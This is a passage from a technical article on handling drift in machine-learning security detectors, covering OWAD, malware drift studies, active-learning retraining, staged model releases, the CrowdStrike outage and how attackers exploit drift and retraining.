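The invented organisation with the backup program has 100 attacks a day, and its detector catches 90 of them. The program's new version has raised false alerts from 100 to 1,000 a day. The team could raise the threshold until false alerts return to 100, but the detector would then catch only 60 attacks, because some attacks score no higher than the backups. A narrow exception for the backup program would instead remove 880 false alerts and hide 2 attacks.

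| | False alerts per day | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new version | 100 | 90 | 10 | 47% |
| New version, old threshold | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 8% |
| New version, higher threshold | 100 | 60 | 40 | 38% |
| New version, narrow exception | 120 | 88 | 12 | 42% |

The higher threshold looks like a success if the team watches only false alerts or precision. The F1 score also rises, from 0.15 to 0.46, while the number of missed attacks grows fourfold. Analysts would not notice the 30 extra missed attacks, because they no longer raise alerts. The team can estimate beforehand how many more attacks the new threshold will miss by replaying known attacks against it.

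A higher threshold can still be the right choice for a day or two. If the analysts can investigate only 190 alerts a day and choose them at random from the 1,090, they will find about 16 attacks. With the higher threshold, they receive 160 alerts, investigate them all, and find 60 attacks. The team should store the events that score between the two thresholds and examine them once the exception is in place.

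### How OWAD links an alarm to an update

In 2023, most research on drift in security dealt with supervised classifiers, but Han and colleagues designed OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection) for anomaly detectors. It detects a shift, selects events for analysts to inspect, and updates the model.

OWAD begins by calibrating the model's scores. Many detectors give nearly all normal events a score between 0.9 and 1, so a shift is hard to see. OWAD replaces each score with the share of earlier normal events that scored the same or lower. If five normal events score 0.92, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.99, their calibrated scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. OWAD converts the scores in between using a fitted curve that never falls. This keeps the events' ranking but spreads normal events evenly from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, about a tenth of new events should fall in each tenth of the scale.

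The next step compares the old and new calibrated scores. OWAD sorts each set into bins and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

P and Q are the shares of events in each bin, and the measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the difference. In two trials with a real shift, one on network traffic and one on supercomputer logs, the p-values without calibration were 0.13 and 0.06, so both shifts would have been missed at the usual 0.05 threshold. With calibration, both p-values were 0.00.

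If OWAD finds a shift, it selects a small set of events that accounts for it. It gives every old and new event a weight m between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

mismatch + λ₁ × labelling cost + λ₂ × indecision

The mismatch is the KL divergence between the new scores and a distribution rebuilt from the selected events. The labelling cost rises when OWAD selects a new event, which an analyst must check, or drops an old one, which analysts have already checked. Indecision is highest when weights are near 0.5. λ₁ sets the importance of the labelling cost and λ₂ sets that of indecision, so a team with few analysts can raise λ₁.

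In a small example from Han and colleagues, OWAD starts with five old and five new events and keeps three old and two new. Analysts label only the two new events, instead of all five, and remove any attacks. They can then see what has become normal from the new events that were kept, and what has stopped being normal from the two old events that were discarded. CADE explains why a single sample is unfamiliar, but not how normal activity has changed as a whole.

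The selection uses only the scores, so two events with the same score are interchangeable, even if one is a backup and the other a theft. The selected events may therefore leave out one of the causes.

Finally, OWAD updates the model by minimising

ordinary training error + λ₃ × Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

θᵢ is one of the model's parameters before the update, θᵢ* is its value afterwards, and Ωᵢ measures how much the model's old knowledge depends on it. The penalty discourages large changes to important parameters. This guards against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses what it learned earlier while learning something new. OWAD computes Ωᵢ from the old events, multiplied by their weights m, so the penalty does little to preserve what the model learned from events that no longer represent normal activity. The penalty itself raised the F-score by only about 2%, so most of OWAD's advantage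 had other causes.

### Results on supercomputer logs

Han and colleagues tested OWAD with DeepLog on logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. They updated each model once, at the first of three successive points, using labels for at most 30% of the new data reserved for updating. The table gives results at all three points.

| Method | F-score | False positives | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
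| No update | 0.74 / 0.66 / 0.42 | 2,404 / 903 / 6,585 | 135 / 34 / 39 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 0.74 / 0.66 / 0.43 | 2,238 / 933 / 6,213 | 233 / 32 / 28 |
| Update with samples chosen by Transcendent | 0.76 / 0.59 / 0.58 | 1,508 / 849 / 3,237 | 552 / 197 / 106 |
| OWAD | 0.82 / 0.72 / 0.65 | 1,491 / 701 / 2,519 | 120 / 34 / 35 |

OWAD removed more than half of the false positives at the third point without missing more anomalies. Ordinary retraining with the same number of labels had almost no benefit. Han and colleagues attributed this to outdated events left in the training data and to choosing new samples only from close to the threshold.

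Even so, OWAD only slowed the decline. Judging by the figures, just under half of its alerts at the third point were correct, compared with about 27% for the unchanged model. The exact scores are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives OWAD 0.89 at the first point for what appears to be the same test. The anomalies in this test were computer faults, not attacks.

OWAD performed worse when Han and colleagues made the single update at the second point instead of the first, with an F-score below 0.45 at the third point. They suggested that the shift had grown too large to repair easily.

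Analysts would have had to label fewer than a thousand distinct log entries to provide the 30% of labels, because many entries were identical. With nearly all the new data labelled, some of the simpler methods did better than OWAD, so OWAD's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels.

### The power-grid trial

Han and colleagues also tried OWAD with a large Chinese electricity company. Between October 2021 and February 2022, they collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices in the system that supervises and controls the grid. They trained a separate DeepLog model for each device and had an analyst judge the alerts. The table shows weekly false alarms on three representative devices.

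| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update made |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, OWAD selected routine records of network volume, which led the researchers to find a large change in the number of users and in the use of FTP, a file transfer service. On device C, it selected records of processes and services starting. A system update in about week 9 had changed the order in which services started after a reboot. Some other shifts came from operators who started a service and forgot to close it.

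One operator took half an hour to label and explain about 200 log entries. The paper reports this figure for device A, but the test found no shift on that device, so the figure is probably for another one.

The trial shows that OWAD can cut false alarms with little effort, but it included no confirmed attacks to test whether the updated models still detected them. OWAD also reported no shift on device A, although false alarms there rose more than fivefold. On device C, a change log might have revealed the system update without any optimisation. OWAD selected the relevant records, but people still had to work out what had happened.

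### What has followed OWAD

Later systems have tried to remove the analyst. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) keeps OWAD's sequence of detection, selection and update but lets the model label the new data. The model measures how similar each sample is to the average normal one, then labels it normal or attack, whichever better fits that similarity. A copy of the old model then guides the update so that pairs of samples it treated as similar remain similar. The researchers chose this method because penalties on parameter changes, like OWAD's, can make training unstable.

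Mousavipour and colleagues reported F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's on network traffic, but their model also learned from labelled attacks, which OWAD does not use. One test dataset had so little normal traffic that they generated 98% of its normal samples artificially. Automatic labelling also means that no person checks the new "normal" data for attacks.

*Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) applies the idea of benign shift to graph anomaly detectors. Its method adjusts the incoming data to fit the existing model, again without labels.

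DriftXpert, the network detector by Zha and colleagues, still asks people for labels, but only for samples that seem to have drifted. When only a small part of the traffic had changed, its macro-precision, which normally averages the precision for drifted and unchanged samples, was 50%. With so little drift, precision for unchanged samples was probably close to 100%. If so, very few of the flagged samples had really drifted, and analysts would have spent most of their labeling time on unchanged traffic.

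### New malware families or changes in old ones

A malware classifier's performance may decline because of a new malware family, a change within a known family, or a change in benign software. Kalný and colleagues attribute malware drift mainly to changes within families. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tested all three explanations on the five largest malware families in the Transcendent dataset of Android apps from 2014 to 2018.

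Researchers trained a linear classifier on apps from the first six months of a dataset. For each later month, they also trained an "oracle", a copy that learned from half of that month's apps as well, and tested both classifiers on the other half. A large gap in performance shows that the month contained something the original training data lacked. Another oracle received only the month's malware in addition to the original data. It did about as well as the oracle that also received the month's benign apps, so changes in benign software explained little of the original classifier's decline.

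The gap grew fastest in three months, and two malware families accounted for most of it. Dnotua had no samples in the original training data, while Airpush was already there but had changed. Adding early Dnotua samples to the training data raised performance considerably, though F1 still fell in some months.

Chow and colleagues then trained a classifier on six months of samples from each family and tested it on the family's later samples. It caught 100% of them for Revmob, 99% for Dnotua, 84% for Dowgin, 51% for Airpush and 37% for Kuguo. Revmob apps kept using the same web addresses, while the most useful features for recognising Airpush changed.

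A change within a family doesn't necessarily harm a detector trained on other families. The classifier trained only on Dowgin detected 94% of Kuguo samples, far more than the one trained on early Kuguo. This may be why Kuguo contributed so little to the overall decline.

The mix of causes depends on the data. Chow and colleagues (2025) compared two Android datasets covering the same years and found that new malware families steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent but not in APIGraph. Families also differ in how much they change. The classifier in *FARM* (2026) assigned 81.4% of evolved samples to the correct known family. It did well on hotbar but made more errors on simda and upatre.

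Readable rules can show an analyst what changed. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) compares the rules that describe a family before and after it evolves, and reports 92.08% accuracy in detecting drift across six families. Alharbi and Syed appear to be describing the same work when they mention artificially evolved variants, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

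Oracles need correct labels, so they can explain a decline only after it has happened, but they can still help in choosing a repair. If a copy of the model trained on half of the recent data does much better than the deployed model on the other half, retraining should help. If it does no better, the fault probably lies in the features, the labels or the pipeline.

### New features or new patterns in old ones

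New software also brings features that did not exist when engineers built the detector. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this feature-space drift. For example, ransomware may start using a new encryption library. In data-space drift, the features stay the same but their values change, such as when ransomware starts writing to many more files.

Chen and colleagues separated the two using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They retrained one neural network every month on the latest three months of data, always with the 20,000 features they had chosen in early 2015. They retrained a second network on the same data but chose its 20,000 features again each month. They trained a third network once and never updated it.

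The unchanged network's performance declined, while the two retrained networks performed almost identically for seven years. Meanwhile, the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any recent app, but these were enough. Tests on 1.5 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018 gave the same result.

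These results seem to conflict with Ceschin and colleagues' experiment, in which the F1 score was higher with a rebuilt feature extractor. But retraining from scratch may account for much of that gain, so engineers can try retraining with the existing features before they rebuild the extractor.

The benefit of new features depended on label quality. Chen and colleagues also tested DroidEvolver, a system that updates itself with its own predicted labels. With correct labels, its F1 score was above 0.8 and new features made almost no difference. With its own labels, the score was only about 0.6 to 0.7, and new features helped. Mousavipour and colleagues' automatic labels could cause similar errors to build up.

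The finding may not apply to detectors that read logs. A malware classifier can ignore a library that is not on its feature list and still use the app's other features, but DeepLog cannot ignore a new log template. When a software release rewords common messages, operators therefore need to repair the template list before they consider retraining.

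## Retraining and releasing an updated model

When legitimate activity or malware has changed permanently, the team needs a new model. It has to decide when to retrain, which data to use and which samples people should label. Then it has to replace a working detector without missing attacks the old one caught.

### On a schedule or on a warning

Retraining on a schedule is easy to plan, because analysts know when labels are due and engineers know when to test a release. But the team does this work even when nothing has changed, and if something changes just after an update, the model isn't retrained on it until the next one. Retraining when a monitor warns of drift avoids both problems if the monitor works. However, monitors can miss slow drift, and after a warning, analysts suddenly have to label data when they may already be busy with extra alerts.

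A monitor's warning also removes only part of the delay before an updated model goes live. Suppose reliable labels take 10 days, training takes one and testing takes seven. With monthly retraining, finished labels wait an average of 15 days for the next training run, so the updated model goes live about 33 days after behaviour changes. If a monitor warns after two days and labelling starts then, the model goes live after 20 days. Labelling and testing take up 17 of those 20 days, and a better monitor wouldn't shorten them.

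Few experiments compare the two policies directly. Mousavipour and colleagues tested their network detector, which updates only after detecting a shift, against SSF, which updates regularly and also when it detects one. Their detector's F1 score was up to 7.42% higher. The two systems also learn in different ways, so the result doesn't show which timing is better.

*Shooting the moving target* (Arun and Arnaldo, 2019) describes how the security company PatternEx updated each model weekly and also retrained when analysts or threat researchers supplied new examples. The company kept 27 "golden datasets" of attacks and benign activity and had deployed models more than 1,000 times at over 30 sites. The paper gives no detection results, so it shows only that weekly updates are practical. A team can follow the same pattern by setting a maximum time between updates and retraining sooner if there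 is a warning.

### Full retraining or an incremental update

The simplest way to update a model is to train a new one on all the old and new data, but each retraining has more data to process. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) report in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that the AV-TEST Institute sees about 450,000 new malware samples a day, or more than 160 million a year.

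An incremental update adjusts the existing model with new data. This is faster than training from scratch but can cause catastrophic forgetting. *MADAR* (2025) describes how an attacker can evade a malware detector updated only on new samples by bringing back an old program that the model no longer recognises. Similarly, an anomaly detector that has lost what it learned from last year's year-end accounting will raise false alarms about this year's.

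| Method | Computing cost and delay | Labels needed | Loss of older knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on all data | High, and rising every month | All old and new labels | Usually small |
| Train from scratch on recent data | Moderate and steady | Labels for the recent period | Large for threats absent from that period |
| Update with new data only | Low | New labels | Often large |
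| Update with new data and a sample of old data | Low to moderate | New labels and those for the sample | Smaller, if the sample is varied |

The last method is called replay. Engineers who cannot store old data can instead penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data, as OWAD does. Research on updating models without forgetting is known as continual learning.

### Choosing what people label

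Active learning directs a limited number of labels to the samples where they should help most. The model scores the new samples, the software picks some for analysts to label, and engineers add those to the training data and update the model. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the samples for which the model's confidence is lowest. Like rejection, it misses samples that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

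In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) set an influential standard for this approach by training a neural network to place similar apps close together. Samples from the same malware family should be as close as possible, those from different malware families within a distance m of each other, and malicious and benign apps at least 2m apart. A new family is therefore more likely to land near other malware than with CADE, whose training pushes all families away from each other.

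To choose apps for labelling, the method treats the model's prediction for a new app as correct and calculates the training error against the app's nearest neighbours in the training data. If the model classifies an app as benign but many of its neighbours are malicious, the error is high and the method sends the app to an analyst.

The researchers updated the model each month and tested it on the next month's apps. The table compares the share of malware this model missed with the share missed by a linear classifier that used uncertainty sampling, which was usually the strongest of the earlier methods. Both models flagged less than 1% of benign apps throughout.

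| Labels per month | Linear, 2013–2018 | New method, 2013–2018 | Linear, 2020–2021 | New method, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

The 2013–2018 apps are from the APIGraph dataset. Chow and colleagues later found that classifiers seem to lose unusually little performance over time on this dataset. Even with 200 labels a month, the method missed more than a quarter of the malware among the newer apps.

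Chen, Ding and Wagner reported that their method reached an F1 score of 89% on APIGraph with 50 labels a month instead of 400, an eightfold reduction. Their improved versions of older methods reached that score with 200 labels a month, and compared with those the reduction was fourfold.

They also recommended a "warm start", which continues training from last month's model instead of starting afresh. A warm start can still use all the old data, so it differs from training on new data alone. In their results for two older selection methods, a warm start gave the higher F1 score in 11 of 16 comparisons. Its effect ranged from a gain of almost 10 points to a loss of almost 10, so a team should test both approaches.

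### A monthly labelling budget

Suppose a company receives 4,000 new apps a month, 400 of them malicious, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to label one. If the company's detector performs as the new method did on the 2013–2018 apps, it can expect these results.

| Labels per month | Analyst hours | Malicious apps missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 61 | 19 |
| 100 | 25 | 55 | 16 |
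| 200 | 50 | 38 | 17 |
| 400 | 100 | 31 | 18 |

The company has to measure on its own data how much additional labels help. Going from 100 to 200 labels takes 25 more hours, and the detector catches 17 more malicious apps. Going from 200 to 400 takes another 50 hours, and the detector catches only six or seven more, so 200 looks like a sensible budget on these figures. But if the detector performs as it did on the 2020–2021 apps, it misses about 111 malicious apps a month with either 50 labels or 200.

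The company shouldn't use all 200 labels on uncertain apps. A reasonable split would be 140 uncertain apps, 40 apps chosen at random and 20 second opinions on earlier labels. Analysts should group near-identical apps before choosing the 140, or one new program could use up those labels. The random apps provide a fairer estimate of performance, because uncertain apps are harder to classify than average. Only about four of the 40 will be malicious, so the company needs to combine many months of random apps to estimate recall. Second opinions matter because early verdicts on malware often change.

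Chen, Ding and Wagner used VirusTotal verdicts in their experiment in place of labels from human analysts. They treated the verdicts as correct and immediately available, although these were collected long after the apps appeared. A real team would get later and less reliable labels, so its results would probably be worse.

### Following a user's changing habits

An anomaly detector that updates itself can adapt to a user's new habits, but it might also learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal. METANOIA, a system by Ying and colleagues, is designed to prevent this by tracking where activity came from.

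METANOIA analyses a computer's activity in 15-minute windows. It first finds processes that behave unusually, then checks each one's suspicion score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Network connections start at 1 because attackers usually come from outside, while files and processes start at 0. Scores spread through events, so a process that reads a suspicious file takes on the file's score multiplied by 0.95.

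METANOIA puts unusual processes with scores below 0.5 into a replay pool, which keeps examples of rare but harmless activity in the model's training data. It leaves more suspicious processes out of the pool and may raise an alert about them after further checks.

The researchers tested it on six DARPA datasets, each covering one to two weeks, and compared it with Kairos, a detector that doesn't keep learning. The figures are averages per dataset, counted in windows.

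| System | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual updates without METANOIA's safeguards | 0.018 | 1.00 | 340 |
| METANOIA without suspicion scores | 0.10 | 1.00 | Not given |
| METANOIA | 0.43 | 0.95 | 6.7 |
| Kairos | 0.33 | 0.66 | 7.3 |

Continual updates alone did not help, but the suspicion scores helped a great deal. METANOIA raised only slightly fewer false alarms than Kairos, and its precision was higher mainly because it found more attacks. Ying and colleagues chose METANOIA's settings using a day from one of the test datasets, which may have improved its results.

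No attack process entered the replay pool in five datasets, but 12 did in the sixth. Its logs didn't record which process had started which, so METANOIA could not spread suspicion from one process to another. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the telemetry. The check also covered only the pool, whereas METANOIA updates its model on all the data from a window, which could include an attack.

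Another weakness of the scoring rule, taken literally, is that a process loses 5% of its suspicion score each time it reads a clean file. A process that has received network data would therefore fall below 0.5 after 13 such reads.

METANOIA still raises false alarms when a user first changes environment, but they stop once the new pattern settles. An update took about a minute on average and at most eight and a half minutes, so METANOIA can keep up with the 15-minute windows.

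### Adapting to a changed network

Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented NetGuard in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*. NetGuard combines active learning with artificial data. It estimates how common each kind of traffic is in the old and new data, then selects samples for people to label that are typical of the new data but rare in the old. Next, a generative model creates artificial examples of rare attacks, and a filter removes those that look benign.

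The researchers used two pairs of datasets. The first pair, CIC-IDS 2017 and 2018, comes from test networks of very different sizes, so the shift between them reflects a change of place as well as time. The second pair is two months of UGR'16, which comes from a Spanish internet provider, with July for training and August for testing. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| Update | CIC-IDS, neural network | UGR'16, neural network | UGR'16, XGBoost |
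|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 68.8 | 74.3 |
| 1% labelled, uncertainty sampling | 74.2 | 68.4 | 90.4 |
| 1% labelled, NetGuard's selection | 81.8 | 70.6 | 90.6 |
| NetGuard's selection and artificial data | 86.0 | 89.7 | 99.3 |
| Full retraining on labelled new data | 93.2 | 93.4 | 99.6 |

With fewer labels on CIC-IDS, NetGuard's selection scored 70.2 with 0.1% of the data labelled and 77.2 with 0.5%. Uncertainty sampling did worse partly because it used 578 of about 800 labels on a single type of attack and none on three others.

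On UGR'16, the choice of samples made little difference, and most of the neural network's gain came from the artificial data. The type of model mattered as much, since XGBoost with plain uncertainty sampling slightly outperformed the neural network with all of NetGuard's methods.

None of the CIC-IDS models would be ready for live use. NetGuard reduced the false positive rate from 55% to 24.5%, but an organisation with 2 million benign events a day would still get about 490,000 false alerts. About three quarters of the 2018 samples were attacks, which made the F1 scores higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. The labelled samples also came from the same period as the test data, so the scores don't measure how long an updated model would stay accurate.

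Mousavipour and colleagues ran a longer test on traffic from Kyoto University. They trained their detector on 2007 data, updated it with 2011 data that the detector had labelled itself, and tested it on each year from 2011 to 2014.

### Models that may need fewer updates

A detector may lose accuracy more slowly if its features describe what a program does. Attackers can easily change a file's size or the pattern of its bytes, but their malware still has to do things like steal data or survive a restart.

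Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Trident*. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro read sandbox reports on the behaviour of 4,307 malicious Windows programs and wrote 13,998 detection rules. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that matched none of 7,006 benign programs, and grouped rules that described the same behaviour.

Trident then takes a majority vote among three judges:

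- A decision-tree model examines the file without running it.
- The rules call a program malicious if more than six groups match, benign if none does, and uncertain otherwise.
- The language model reads the behaviour report, but Trident consults it only when the other two disagree.

The researchers used BODMAS, a collection of timestamped Windows programs. They trained on programs from September 2019, tested on programs from the next 12 months, and used the second month to choose settings.

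| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Behaviour rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

The unchanged decision trees' F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's was the same at the end as at the start. In the last two months, the trees missed about 15% of malware even from families they had been trained on. The rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases, never missed more than 7% of malware from those families.

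Trident matched monthly retraining without new labels, but this saved only about 70 labels a month, because the retrained model used labels for a random 1% of each month's files. Trident also needs a sandbox report for every file, and each report can take five minutes or more. It works only if the malware shows malicious behavior in the sandbox. Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short reports, often because the program had crashed or detected the sandbox.

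Gemini's training data extended to January 2025, so the model may have seen information about malware from 2019 and 2020. To check whether this explained the rules' success, Saul and colleagues collected malware from 2026, wrote new rules from 4,307 samples, and tested them on another 589. Recall was 93.9%, close to the earlier figure for rules alone, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation. However, both sets of samples came from 2026, so the test does not show that the rules would keep working on later malware.

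Google retired the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro during this work, so the researchers had to switch to Gemini 3.1. Saved rules keep working after such a switch, but the language model's verdicts on the same files and logs may change. A new version may also refuse more requests. In an early trial on 1,000 reports, Gemini gave no verdict on three malicious programs because of its content restrictions. The team should record the version in use and test a replacement like any other software release.

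### When a better model makes new mistakes

A new model can be more accurate overall and still miss attacks that the old one caught. David Krisiloff, who worked on this problem at the security company FireEye, called these new errors "bad churn" in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (2019).

Krisiloff trained a classifier on Windows files from January to August 2017 and collected its errors on files from September and October. He then updated it in three ways and tested each version on files from November and December.

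| Version | Accuracy | New errors, as a share of all test files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.10% | – |
| Retrained from scratch | 99.33% | 0.12% |
| Original with 100 more decision trees | 99.34% | 0.05% |
| Retrained with less weight on the original's errors | 99.38% | 0.09% |

The model retrained from scratch made 246 new errors. Judging by the percentages, it also corrected roughly 700 old ones. The incremental update made just 113 new errors, but incremental updating works only if the old and new models use the same features.

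New scores can also disrupt other tools that use them. In one of Krisiloff's examples, a system raises an alert when a web address scores above 0.9, or above 0.5 if the address is also on a blocklist. If retraining raises the scores of all ".com" addresses, the system will raise more alerts even though nobody has changed its rules.

Ghiani and colleagues measured the same problem in Android malware detectors that learn incrementally. Their negative flip rate is the share of samples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The positive flip rate is the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

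new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose an organisation tests two candidate models on 1,000 old malicious files. The first corrects 20 of the current model's errors and makes 10 new ones, while the second corrects 50 and makes 40. Both improve accuracy by one percentage point, but the second misses four times as many files that the current model catches.

In the experiments, up to 3–6% of malware that a detector had caught escaped it after an update. The researchers reduced this by adding a penalty to training:

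ordinary training error + λ × Σ (α + β × c) × ½ (new output − old output)²

Here c is 1 if the old model classified the sample correctly and 0 otherwise, and λ, α and β are settings. The penalty discourages the new model from giving different outputs from the old one, especially where the old one was right. It reduced new errors by up to half and kept detection competitive in most cases. Unless α is zero, the penalty also discourages the new model from correcting old mistakes, so a strong penalty could slow adaptation.

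### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty content update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. The company apologised for a "widespread outage" in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The update contained hand-written detection logic, which CrowdStrike keeps separate from its machine-learning models, so model drift did not cause the crashes.

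The fault is still relevant to those models because it came from mismatched inputs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for a new type of detection listed 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first live updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value, so the software tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

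CrowdStrike's pre-release content checker also missed the fault, because it was written on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be present. The same kind of mismatch can occur between a feature pipeline and a model, and earlier successful releases don't show that a new one is safe if none of them used the faulty field. CrowdStrike added checks on the number of inputs and tests that require a specific value in every field.

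CrowdStrike also began releasing this kind of content in stages. An update now goes first to a small "canary" group and then to successively larger groups, with time to collect data at each stage. The company withdraws an update if crashes, slowdowns or a surge of false alarms appear. Customers can choose when and where to install these updates.

### From a trained model to a live one

A cautious release starts with a regression test, which checks that the new model still catches old attacks. The team should keep a permanent collection of past incidents and important malware families, and leave some of it out of training, since a model can easily recognise examples it has just learned from. The team should also list every attack that the old model caught and the new one misses, because an average detection rate would hide them. A missed attack from a serious past incident should block the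 release. If the new model misses a less important file, a signature can temporarily detect it, but the signature may fail if an attacker alters the file slightly.

The next step is shadow running, in which the new model processes live data but only the old model's alerts reach the normal queue. Suppose the old model raises 27 alerts a day and the new one 30, with 20 in common. Reviewers only need to compare the seven alerts the new model drops with the ten it adds. This comparison shows how the new model handles current activity but can't reveal attacks that both models miss.

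If the new model runs on employees' computers, a fault in the software can crash them even during a shadow run, when nobody sees the model's alerts. The team should first run it on a central copy of the data or on a few machines.

A staged rollout limits the damage from any remaining fault. The first group should include every important operating system, software version and type of user, because a fault that affects only servers won't appear in a group of office laptops. Small groups reveal crashes quickly but are slow to reveal a moderate rise in false alerts. If a new model would double an organisation's false alerts from 20 a day to 40, the daily average in a group with 1% of the machines would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. That group would need 100 days to collect as much evidence as the whole organisation produces in one day, while a group with a quarter of the machines would need four. Shadow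 running on all the data can reveal such a change sooner.

The team must also be able to roll back to the old version. It should store each model with its parser, template list, feature code, threshold and exceptions, because an old model may fail with new features. Before the release, the team should set the conditions for rollback, such as any crash, any missed test attack, or more than 40 alerts in a day.

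Rollback must also work after the detector has failed. CrowdStrike's driver loads early as Windows starts, and a computer that crashes at that point may be unable to download a fix. The team should therefore practise restoring the old version on a computer that cannot start normally. After a rollback, the team should run the old model on events recorded while the new one was live, in case the new one missed an attack.

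## How attackers exploit drift, monitoring and retraining

Attackers can exploit a detector that learns from new data through poisoning, which means placing data in the training set so that the resulting model errs in the way they want. If the detector stops learning, it becomes a fixed target for evasion, which means altering a malicious file or action so that the detector accepts it.

Attackers can take advantage of a changing environment in four ways, which need different access and call for different defences.

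| Case | Access the attacker needs | Evidence | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading an outdated model | A similar model, or a scanner to test files on | Experiments, and reports of malware developers using public scanners | Regular updates and a second, different kind of detector |
| Acting while a legitimate change floods analysts with alerts | A way into the target, and good timing | Mostly indirect, from floods that attackers create themselves | Grouping alerts by cause |
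| Gradually shifting what an adaptive detector accepts as normal | The ability to produce activity the detector learns from | Experiments on recorded data | Robust statistics, limits on each source and a frozen reference model |
| Poisoning the samples chosen for retraining | The ability to submit files to a source that the trainers use | Experiments and one suspected incident | Records of where data came from, and limits on each source |

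### Evading an outdated model

An attacker can prepare to evade detection without touching the target's network. According to research that Saul and colleagues cite, malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes an experiment on a deployed commercial antivirus engine. Researchers found that its model strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files, and malware containing those sequences got past it.

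A model that never changes gives attackers unlimited time for such tests. It may also become easier to fool as it ages, even if attackers learn nothing new about it. In May 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) reported a test of this idea on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of model, including random forests and several neural networks, under three protocols:

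- **Same year.** They trained and tested a model on apps from one year.
- **No updates.** They trained a model on one year and tested it on later years.
- **Cumulative retraining.** They trained a model on all apps up to a given year and tested it on later ones.

They then looked for small changes to an app's features that would make a simple stand-in model misclassify it, and tested the same changes on the seven real models. This attack requires data like the defender's but no access to the defender's model. Some models used 166 declared features, such as the permissions an app requests. Others used how often the app made each of 288 system calls while running on a phone or an emulator (software that imitates a phone).

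The table shows accuracy on unaltered and altered apps. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy on altered apps fell below the same-year level.

| Features | Retraining | Unaltered apps | Altered apps | Points lost since training year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, emulator data | None | 80.7% | 49.8% | 10.5 |
| Declared, emulator data | Cumulative | 82.7% | 56.3% | 3.6 |
| Declared, phone data | None | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 |
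| Declared, phone data | Cumulative | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| System calls, emulator | None | 74.3% | 72.8% | 18.0 |
| System calls, emulator | Cumulative | 60.5% | 57.2% | 22.7 |
| System calls, phone | None | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 |
| System calls, phone | Cumulative | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 |

Models lost more robustness to altered inputs as their training data aged, with a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.76 between the age gap and the loss. For declared features, ordinary drift does not explain all of the loss, because in several tests accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on unaltered ones. For system calls, results for altered and unaltered apps stayed within about three points of each other, so most of the loss was ordinary drift.

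Retraining recovered only part of the lost robustness for declared features. For system calls, it lowered accuracy on both altered and unaltered apps. The researchers suggest that old samples can dilute what a model learns about recent apps. The amount of data also did not fully explain the gains. On declared features from phones, a model trained on a sample of the cumulative data no larger than a single year's scored 64.2% on altered apps, better than the model trained on all of it.

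The summary figures are not fully consistent. A drop from 80.7% to 49.8% means that the changes overturned at least 38% of correct verdicts, but the paper reports a success rate of 22% for that test.

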